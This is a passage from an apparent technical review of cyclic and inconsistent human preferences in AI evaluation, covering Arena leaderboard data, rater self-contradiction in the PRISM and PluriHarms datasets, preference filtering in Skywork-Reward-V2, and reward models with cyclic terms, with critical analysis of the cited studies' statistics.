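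Confirming such a cycle would take many votes. For a 95% interval to exclude an even split, a 52% majority needs about 2,400 votes and a 51% majority about 9,600. Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison between each pair of models in the early Arena votes and the second source, so some edges may rest on very few votes. The cycle in the early Arena data also involves weak models that visitors had little reason to distinguish carefully.

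### Inconsistent odds without a cycle

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the strengths of preference add up. For each pair of models, they compared the direct result with the one implied by the pair's results against shared opponents. This amounts to averaging the curl over the triangles that contain the pair. For unrelated models, the two results agreed on average, with a slope of 0.99, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts 1.

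Related models were a consistent exception. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. On the log-odds scale the gap is 0.19, roughly eight times the sampling error of the direct result. To measure this effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score difference by a factor that depends on how the two models are related:

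log-odds of i beating j = k(i, j) · (s(i) − s(j))

| Pair | Factor k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Unrelated models | 1 (reference) | |

This is likely because near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so voters' tastes matter more. The effect remained when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week or for each of 20 prompt topics, so changes over time and broad differences between topics can't explain it, but differences between voters might.

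This kind of inconsistency can't create a majority cycle because k is always positive, so the model with the higher score still wins the majority. Correcting for the effect moved no model more than three ranks on the leaderboard, and no related pair swapped places.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives a similar formula by assuming that raters give some comparisons more attention than others, which scales the log-odds by a different amount on each pair. If the true score gaps are 1, 1 and 2 but raters give the last pair only half as much attention, the log-odds become 1, 1 and 1, and the triangle has a curl of 1 without a cycle. The theory also gives raters default choices that don't depend on the score, which could produce a real cycle. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make votes between similar models less decisive, whereas Arena voters judged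 such pairs more decisively.

To look for cycles directly, they fitted a model that can represent intransitive win rates by giving each language model four extra parameters. On held-out votes, it reduced the prediction error by at most 0.0002 per vote, from a baseline of about 1.05, and on new pairs of language models it predicted worse than the plain scores. If strong, stable cycles were common on Arena, this model should have predicted much better.

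The misfit between the votes and the scores was still 1.71 times what chance alone would produce in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in a smaller release from 2025. Cycles may explain some of the excess, but votes by the same visitor or on similar prompts also tend to be correlated, which increases the misfit even without a cycle.

### Fragile top places

A leaderboard can be unstable even if its data contain no cycles. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank at the top. It also cites an attack in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

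This is consistent with the stable order that Bakshi and colleagues found. They adjusted the odds between related models and looked at the whole list, while the study of dropped votes searched for the few votes that most affect the top places. When two leading models have almost equal scores, a few votes can change which one ranks higher.

### Judgements by AI

Cycles within a prompt are much easier to study with AI judges, because a language model can compare every pair of answers at little cost. In another experiment, Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges compare all 28 pairs of eight answers to each of 200 prompts, in both orders. The comparison graph for each prompt therefore has 21 independent cycles. They used these judgements to study how adding a similar answer changes a choice among three, not to count cycles.

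*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for cycles among three models' answers to the same instruction, counting a win when the judge's preference for one answer exceeds 52.5%. Some triplets combine models of very different strength, and others include two that are nearly equal. The AI judges' preferences formed cycles in these tests, and the patterns were similar without the 52.5% threshold. *ELSPR* (2025) uses graphs of AI judgements to find non-transitive preferences and remove them from the data used to train other AI judges.

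Cycle rates for AI judges are poor evidence about human ones. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tests rankings made by having an AI judge compare every model with one fixed opponent, so the comparison graph is a star and has no loops. For a dozen opponents, these rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.96 with the judge's ranking from all pairs, but only 0.43 to 0.54 with Arena's human ranking. A tau of 0.5 means two rankings order one pair in four differently. An AI judge can therefore be almost free of contradictions and still disagree with human voters.

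### Skywork-Reward-V2: filtering inconsistent pairs

Some developers try to remove inconsistent preferences before training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main reward models on the 26 million left after curation. They acknowledge that human preferences are often intransitive, and expect cycles mostly among near-ties, subjective tasks and groups of raters who disagree.

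Liu and colleagues first use language models to label each pair by task, how objective the choice is, and how controversial it is. About 75% of pairs were objective and 74% had low controversy. They report from an internal analysis that cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the remaining quarter.

Next, they train a reward model and test it on pairs that people have checked. Where the model makes a mistake, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs for relabelling. Where it is right but unsure, they retrieve fewer, such as four when it gives the correct answer a 60% chance. Language models then relabel these pairs, using human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the remaining millions of pairs go through automatic filters. One filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a "gold" reward model, trained on human-checked data alone, and also with either the best earlier reward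 model or the AI judges.

Liu and colleagues write that if the original labels form cycles that contradict the gold model, the filter corrects or down-weights the edges involved. However, the procedure they describe keeps, relabels, flips or discards pairs without assigning weights. It also doesn't search for cycles, but checks each pair separately and relies on conflicts showing up as disagreement with a reward model.

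The evidence that this improves the labels is fairly strong. In a sample check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it flipped. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on an early version of the data.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
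| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with flipped pairs added | 83.0 |

But neither result compares the number of cycles before and after filtering, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from resolving intransitivity. Fixing ordinary labelling errors on prompts with only two answers would raise the same numbers.

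The filter would also remove real cycles. The gold model gives each answer one score, so any set of labels that agrees with it follows a ranking. If raters truly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three labels must contradict the gold model, and the filter would drop or flip it. A low cycle rate in the filtered data would therefore not be evidence that the raters' preferences rarely form cycles.

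Human checking narrows the data in a similar way. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences. This filtering may still be worthwhile for training a reward model, since a single score can't represent a cycle, but it makes the curated dataset unsuitable for measuring how common cycles are.

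### What a test for cycles would need

To reveal cycles, a dataset needs fixed answers to each prompt, and raters must compare every pair among at least three of them. Arena's votes don't meet the first requirement because the models write new answers for each visitor. Four answers per prompt are a reasonable minimum. They give three independent cycles and require six comparisons, which a rater can finish in one sitting. For larger sets of n answers, the planned design that fills every loop needs only 2n − 3 pairs. Seven answers then need 11 comparisons instead of 21, but give five independent cycles instead of 15.

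Raters should see one pair at a time, with pairs from other prompts in between. If they see four answers on one screen, they may rank them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The study also needs random left-right placement to counter position bias and a "no difference" button to detect ties. The published data should include every individual vote with a rater ID.

The choice of answers also matters, because even careless raters will rarely produce a cycle when one answer is clearly best and another clearly worst. Tversky found cycles using lotteries that traded off one advantage against another. The equivalent here would be answers that differ in accuracy, brevity and tone, with none best on all three.

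The number of raters needed depends on whether the question is about groups or individuals. To confirm a majority cycle among three answers, researchers must establish all three majorities. The table gives the votes needed per pair for an 80% chance of confirming the cycle, if the researchers choose the triangle and its direction in advance, test each majority at the 5% level, and can treat the three results as independent.

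| True majority on each pair | Votes needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 67% | about 80 |
| 60% | about 240 |
| 55% | about 960 |
| 52% | about 6,000 |

If every rater has a consistent ranking and judges all three pairs, the majorities in a cycle can't average more than two thirds, so detecting even the strongest such cycle takes about 80 raters. With 60% majorities, a prompt with four answers needs 240 raters, each casting one vote for each of the six pairs, or 1,440 votes in total. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that Liu and colleagues estimate for their own annotation, those votes would cost between $144 and about $1,000 per prompt. MultiPref's 41,844 judgements would cover only 29 such prompts.

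A study of individual raters can spread the same number of judgements much more widely. If each rater judges all six pairs of responses to a prompt, 41,844 judgements give almost 7,000 sessions with four triangles each, or about 27,900 triangles. Most of the cycles in them could be mistakes, so the study should also repeat some pairs to measure how often raters contradict themselves. Suppose a rater has a consistent ranking but makes an independent mistake on each pair with probability e. A triangle is then circular with probability e(1 − e), and two answers on the same pair differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If raters change their answer on 20% of repeated pairs, mistakes alone should make about 10% of triangles circular. A rate well above that would suggest either cyclic preferences or mistakes that are more common on some pairs than on others. Repeating every pair in a smaller sample could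 check whether mistakes are uneven in this way.

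## PRISM and PluriHarms: raters who contradict themselves

Preference datasets rarely repeat questions on purpose, so measuring how often raters contradict themselves means searching for accidental repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training chatbots with reward models.) They compared the scores that one rater gave to identical or similar items, but did not look for cycles. They concluded that many answers in such datasets may not express a preference at all.

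### Two sets of ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people online, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person typed an opening prompt and scored up to four answers from different models by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the rater. The best-scoring model continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn, which the rater also scored. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

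Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 harm ratings for *PluriHarms* from 100 people in the United States, who all rated the same 150 prompts. Raters imagined that a chatbot gave a helpful and accurate answer to each prompt, and rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top. Each rater saw the prompts in a different random order. Li and colleagues excluded eight other people who failed attention checks.

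A language model wrote the PluriHarms prompts by turning each of 5,692 seed prompts into 11 variants, from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of these variants, favouring borderline cases.

As with other ratings, one rater's scores can't form a cycle in either dataset, but a rater can score the same item differently when it comes up again.

### One answer, two scores

For the test-retest check, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity by comparing language-model embeddings of the texts, with identical texts scoring 1. They then narrowed the search in steps.

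| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.90, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical answers | 65 |
| Answers from the same model | 44 |

The scores in the last 44 pairs differ by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by hand into four categories.

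| Category | Explanation for the two scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot, from whatever stood out | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or the task | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cared but had not made up their mind | 1 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

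The 44 cases show that large contradictions occur, but not how often, because the search kept only inconsistent pairs. The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They saw no plausible basis for a preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

Some of these repeats may have been scored at the same time. From the second turn on, PRISM raters scored two answers from the same model, which can be identical. One example is a reply to someone who has just said thanks for investment advice. A rater is unlikely to have reached the same point in two conversations, so the two copies probably appeared together. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, so the rater may have moved only one of the sliders.

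Other evidence suggests that most repeat ratings are closer together. Kirk and colleagues also found a narrow spread when people scored duplicate answers, so they recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs of answers after a long delay and in reverse order. Ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, or 5% to 8% of its range.

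### The same request in other words

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters responded to wording rather than meaning. They found seven pairs of prompts with a similarity above 0.70, which gave 673 observations. They judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. An observation counted as inconsistent if the scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, or if the less harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher.

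| Subject of the two prompts | Expected | Mean harm ratings | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding flaws in software | equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | first is worse | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3.0% |
| School records | second is worse | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
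| Cruelty to a cat | second is worse | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Self-injury | second is worse | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of observations on equivalent pairs were inconsistent, compared with 7.9% on the other pairs. The most extreme rater scored one of the two reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group scored the first prompt 15 points higher, so many of them apparently saw a difference too. Li and colleagues' method makes a difference more likely, because it produced variants of one request that were meant to differ in harm, and two prompts this similar may well be such variants.

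Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. Yet the group's mean shifted by 17.7 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with only two people changing a score that much.

### A check that needs no repeats

The third diagnostic compares a rater's scores on one topic with the same rater's scores in general. It has four steps:

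1. Three language models assign the PluriHarms prompts to 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. Only labels on which all three agree count.
2. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, compute the variance of the rater's scores.
3. Draw random sets of the same size from all of that rater's scores, and average their variances.
4. Divide the variance from step 2 by the average from step 3.

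Ghafouri and colleagues call the result the inconsistency ratio. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This interpretation is doubtful because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose a rater gives five prompts about self-harm scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same scores next week. If the rater's other scores are equally spread out, the ratio is about 1, although the rater is perfectly consistent. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 80 without reading further gets a ratio of 0. The ratio therefore measures how far the topic alone determines a rater's scores, not whether the rater would repeat them.

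### Typical raters

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is common among ordinary raters rather than confined to a few unreliable ones. When a gap of at least 15 points counts as inconsistent, the median rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of similar pairs in PluriHarms and 56.4% in PRISM.

Both figures are probably far too high. The test-retest check gave 136 inconsistent pairs. At the same thresholds, the PRISM count used to calculate the median includes 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 similar pairs. Most of these similar pairs are probably answers by different models to the same opening prompt, since PRISM contains 42,306 such pairs. The task asked raters to give good and bad answers different scores. In an earlier draft, only 26.55% of PRISM raters had any inconsistency, which would make the median zero.

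The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. It includes 240 gaps of at least 15 points, but in about 106 of them the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful.

The earlier finding that PluriHarms raters form a continuous range, with no separate group of bad raters, has better support. Raters' average inconsistency ratios are mostly below 1. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variance, and differences between raters for only about 11%. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predict the ratio. Whatever the ratio measures, it depends more on the theme than on the rater, so removing a few raters would not eliminate it.

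### Filtering raters and harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency ratio to see how inconsistency affects safety data. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

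The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when raters were drawn only from the low-ratio half instead of from all raters, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the high-ratio half. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but 17 of 150 is 11%. The larger figure appears to add the 17 and the 11. The 13 points are also the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

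An 11% change in harm labels would still matter for a safety filter, but PluriHarms exaggerates the effect because it was built to include many borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily. The experiment also doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. The filter favours strict raters, and part of the link between strictness and low ratios may come from the scale. If a rater scores nearly every prompt on a dangerous topic close to 100, those scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

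### Noise or no preference?

Even a real contradiction doesn't prove that a rater has no preference. Suppose a rater has a fixed opinion of every item, but each slider score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two scores for the same item would differ by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 3% of the time. On the three equivalent PluriHarms pairs, the observed shares were 29% and 17%. Ordinary imprecision could therefore explain the moderate gaps, but not most of the large ones. The hypothetical rater would still put two items that are really 40 points apart in the right order more than 99% of the time.

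A rater's scale can also drift. Someone who becomes stricter over an hour will give a repeated answer a lower score. This drift mostly cancels out when a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as it did for Netflix ratings from the same month.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They regard choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. They are more concerned about raters with no preference at all, and about scores that depend on wording or presentation order. Two scores for one item aren't enough to distinguish a missing preference from a noisy one. Scoring two items many times would be, because the averages would converge if the rater had no preference between them and stay apart otherwise.

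Repeating the ratings more times would not remove the effects of wording and presentation, which can shift all raters' scores in the same direction. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had new raters score answers from PRISM. Those who read the answers gave almost the same average score as the original raters, but those who listened to them gave scores about 7 points higher on average.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) makes a stronger case that raters construct their preferences. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. People's explanations are therefore poor evidence of why they chose an answer, although some of the explanations still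 matched the original choice. The result doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw both answers again.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a preference. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are not the same thing. On that view, a rater may choose consistently without expressing a preference, for example by always clicking the left button. This rater would look perfectly consistent unless a pair was repeated in reverse order.

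### Repeats and cycles

Repeated questions and graph residuals detect different kinds of inconsistency. A rater who follows a cyclic rule, as some of Tversky's students may have done, can give the same answer each time a question is repeated. Cycles can also arise by accident when a rater has a clear ranking, and to rule this out an analyst needs to use repeated questions to estimate how often raters answer by mistake.

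The two cases are easier to tell apart when raters repeat whole triangles, the test suggested earlier for choices like those of Tversky's students. Suppose a rater changes their answer on 20% of repeated pairs, and slips are independent and equally likely on every pair. A triangle that was circular the first time will form the same cycle again about 8% of the time if the rater has a ranking, and about 70% of the time if they follow a cyclic rule.

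Estimating one person's noise level takes more repeats than most studies could fit in. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch most people who click at random, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many cycles to expect from noise. If a rater changes 4 of 20 answers, their true rate of changing answers could be from about 6% to 44%, so slips alone might make 3% to 22% of their triangles circular.

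The average PRISM rater scored only 49 answers, so 15 to 20 repeats per rater would add at least 30% to the work. A study like PRISM would have to pool repeats from many raters. Pooling gives a good estimate of the average noise level, but a rater who is noisier than average could then appear to have cyclic preferences.

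## Reward models that add a cyclic term to the score

If a rater keeps producing the same cycle when asked the same questions again, the cycle is part of the rater's preferences. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce such a cycle, so some researchers have built reward models with a second term that can. To judge whether this term helps, we need to know what an ordinary reward model does with cyclic votes.

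### Bradley–Terry scores and cyclic votes

Suppose first that every item has its own free score, chosen by maximum likelihood. In the binomial model that Okahara and colleagues start from, raising item i's score slightly changes the log-likelihood by 1 − P(i over j) for each win over j and by −P(i over j) for each loss. At the best scores these changes cancel, so for every item i

wins of i = sum over j of n(i, j) · P(i over j)

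where n(i, j) is the number of votes on the pair. The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each item as the item really had. It can be wrong about single pairs, but at each item the errors sum to zero. The misfit, counted in votes, is a pure circulation, just like HodgeRank's residual.

The original votes in the earlier five-item example show this. Each pair had 20 votes.

| Pair | Actual wins | HodgeRank, margin scale | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry misfit |
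|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 | 12 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| B over C | 15 | 12 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| C over D | 15 | 12 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| A over D | 13 | 16 | 15.9 | −2.9 |
| B over E | 16 | 16 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| A over E | 18 | 18 | 17.6 | 0.4 |

A won 46 of its 60 comparisons, and both methods predict 46. They distribute the wins differently because HodgeRank makes the margins add up along each path, while the Bradley–Terry model makes the log-odds add up.

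HodgeRank scores can differ from Bradley–Terry scores even when HodgeRank is run on log-odds, because HodgeRank then balances the misfit in log-odds, while Bradley–Terry balances it in votes. Okahara and colleagues point out that even a complete, balanced design doesn't guarantee that Bradley–Terry scores recover the gradient component. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 82% of the votes, or log-odds of 1.5. Least squares on the log-odds puts neighbouring items 1.00 apart, while maximum likelihood puts them 1.06 apart.

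Cyclic votes also make the scores depend on which pairs raters compare most. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 75% of 20 votes, all three scores are equal. If the A–B pair gets 60 votes instead, with A still winning 75%, A ranks first, C second and B last, although C beats A. HodgeRank gives the same order. If the votes fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, extra votes on one pair would make the scores more precise without changing them.

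A neural reward model has no free score for each answer. It usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text. Setting the derivatives for those weights to zero gives one equation per feature:

sum over answers of (actual wins − predicted wins) · feature = 0

If one feature were length, the total length of the winning answers would be the same in the data and the predictions, but the model could still mispredict how often any single answer wins. Training also tends to stop after one or two passes through the data, before even the feature totals match exactly. A real reward model's misfit therefore includes ranking errors as well as cycles, so an added term can improve predictions by correcting only the ranking errors.

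### Answers as points on a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the score with a short list of numbers, or vector. In their General Preference Model, the simplest version gives each answer two numbers, a and b, and computes

log-odds of i beating j = a(i) · b(j) − b(i) · a(j)

Swapping the answers flips the sign, as an edge flow requires. For longer vectors v, the model applies the same formula to each successive pair of numbers and adds the results. In matrix notation, the sum is v(i)ᵀ W v(j), where W is skew-symmetric, meaning it equals minus its transpose. The idea predates language models, and according to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), decision theorists had used such forms to extend standard utility theory to cyclic preferences.

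If each answer is represented by two numbers, it can be plotted as a point on a plane. When all the points lie on a circle of radius 1, the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j, so each answer beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Put rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°. Rock then beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. A scaling factor computed from the prompt strengthens or weakens these preferences. For example, a factor of five raises the 70% to 99%.

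The network needs to process each answer only once. Older models that can represent cycles process two answers together, so comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 passes instead of 100, and the result can depend on which answer comes first.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which b is 1 for every answer, since the formula then reduces to a(i) − a(j). However, Zhang and colleagues normally fix the length of every vector at 1, which rules this case out. A ranking then has to fit within half a circle, and the log-odds of A beating C no longer equal the sum of those for A beating B and B beating C. With A at 0°, B at 80° and C at 160°, A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 0.98 each, but A beats C with log-odds of only 0.34.

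If its vectors have enough dimensions and can be of any length, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise log-odds, including the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it can learn cycles, using three-answer examples from UltraFeedback that GPT-4 had rated on several criteria. In one of four sets of these examples, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. The vector model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in all four sets. The Bradley–Terry model correctly predicted between 50% and 63%, and no ranking can get more than two thirds of the preferences in a three-answer cycle right.

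This shows that the network can store a cycle, but no rater expressed these cycles. Zhang and colleagues created them by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so the cycles provide no evidence about how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

### The hybrid model

A vector model has to use the same numbers for the ranking and the cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proposed giving each its own term. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model computes

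log-odds of i beating j = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

where r is an ordinary score. One language model produces both r and v.

Their main argument is that the vector model can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle if each answer has only two numbers. The members of a cycle must surround the centre of the circle, but an answer can beat only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so it can't beat them all. With four numbers, the first two can represent the cycle while the other two put the winner ahead of all its members.

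Huang and colleagues also state that for any fixed vector length, some cycle allows no such winner. Their proof establishes this only when the cycle's vectors are fixed in advance and repeat the same circle in every pair of numbers. Their four-number construction works for a cycle of any length, so a model can avoid the problem if its vectors are not fixed in advance. Vector length is a real concern only if the model must also reproduce many other preferences, such as the exact strengths in a large table.

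The hybrid model handles this case more directly. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each have a score of 0 and a fourth option has a score of 2. The cyclic term can't exceed 1 in this example, so the fourth option beats each of the others with log-odds of at least 1, or at least 73% of the time, while the other three still form a cycle. In practice, Huang and colleagues limit the score r to a fixed range for stability, so the fourth option is guaranteed to be favored only if that range is wide enough compared with the cyclic term.

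Adding a score doesn't make the model more expressive than lengthening its vectors would. The score and a constant 1 act as one more pair of numbers, so apart from the limits on size, a hybrid with two-number vectors is a four-number vector model with one number held constant. But the hybrid may learn a ranking more easily.

### When the split is unique

The vector term can contain a ranking too, so the two terms don't automatically separate ranking from cycles. Huang and colleagues show that the split is unique if the vector term averages to zero for every answer over all its possible opponents. This holds if the vectors average to zero.

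This is the Hodge decomposition again, on the log-odds scale. When every pair counts equally, an answer's HodgeRank score is the average of its edge values. A vector term that averages to zero for every answer therefore doesn't change the scores, so it has no gradient component.

Training does not force the vectors to average to (0, 0), and Huang and colleagues report that they don't. In a hybrid with two-number vectors trained on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). Because each vector has length 1, this implies that, on average over prompts, at least 28% of the "cyclic" term's squared size is a ranking. The size of the term is therefore a poor measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

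The problem can be fixed after training. For a given set of answers with mean vector m, subtracting m from every vector and adding v(i)ᵀ W m to each score r(i) makes the two terms the true gradient and cyclic components without changing any prediction. Unlike the Bayesian model for animal contests, the hybrid gives no measure of how certain the cyclic part is.

### Benchmark results

Huang and colleagues first tested the models on artificial preferences that combined a cycle of three answers with a fourth answer that beat all three. They built the cycles by switching criteria, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the winner, then approached 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid learned the winner faster than a vector model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. With two numbers, the vector model failed to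 learn the cycle.

They then trained all the models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. The overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. In five domains, a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and every correct answer should score above every wrong one.

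| Model | Gemma-2B, average | Gemma-2B, Ties | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 37.25 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
| Vector, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 38.24 | 70.08 | 71.57 |
| Vector, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 37.25 | 69.69 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid, score + 2 numbers | 57.63 | 39.22 | 70.95 | 74.51 |
| Hybrid, score + 4 numbers | 57.12 | 39.22 | 70.67 | 74.51 |

The best hybrid scored 1.23 points higher than the best alternative on Gemma and 0.85 points higher on Llama. On Gemma, this amounts to 38 more prompts answered correctly out of 1,865. If two equally good models differed in correctness on 10% of prompts, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.9 points. With only one reported score per model, these gains are weak evidence that the hybrid is better.

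Removing single components from the hybrid had effects of similar size, changing the average by −1.14 to +0.58 points. Two of the reduced versions on Llama beat every full model in the table.

Huang and colleagues take the Ties result as evidence that the hybrid handles complex preferences better. But Ties has only 102 prompts, so the gains over Bradley–Terry amount to two prompts on Gemma and one on Llama. Ties also doesn't require a cyclic term, since a scalar model can give all the correct answers equal scores. The other domains don't test cycles, because they only check whether the correct answer beats the three wrong ones, whose order doesn't matter.

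The Bradley–Terry baseline also varies a lot between studies. On the older RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues reported 74.85 for Bradley–Terry on Gemma and up to 82.29 for their vector model, a gain of over seven points. When Huang and colleagues trained the models themselves, Bradley–Terry scored 79.76 and the best vector model 80.99. The gain fell to 1.23 points, mostly because the baseline was stronger.

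Better data make a larger difference than the cyclic term. Malik and colleagues reported a score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that gives each answer a single score and is built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is 13 points above the best hybrid.

### Training chatbots with the hybrid

Huang and colleagues next used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot by self-play. In each of three rounds, the chatbot wrote five answers per prompt and the preference model compared them. Training then made the answers that won more often more likely. The table shows the chatbot's win rates against two versions of GPT-4 after the third round, with GPT models as judges. AlpacaEval's figures correct for answer length.

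| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma-based | AlpacaEval, Llama-based | Arena-Hard, Gemma-based | Arena-Hard, Llama-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Vector | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

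The hybrid with changing weights beat Bradley–Terry by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard with the Gemma-based preference models, but by only 1.3 and 1.0 points with the Llama-based ones. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, the Llama-based hybrid with changing weights scored 7.86 out of 10, below the untrained chatbot's 8.07.

The length correction matters because vector models tend to favour long answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot trained with the vector model won 45.6% of comparisons, compared with 42.1% for the one trained with Bradley–Terry, but its answers were 17% longer. After correction for length, its win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% for the Bradley–Terry chatbot.

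The changing weights reveal something about the cyclic term. Huang and colleagues emphasise the ranking first and bring the cycles in gradually:

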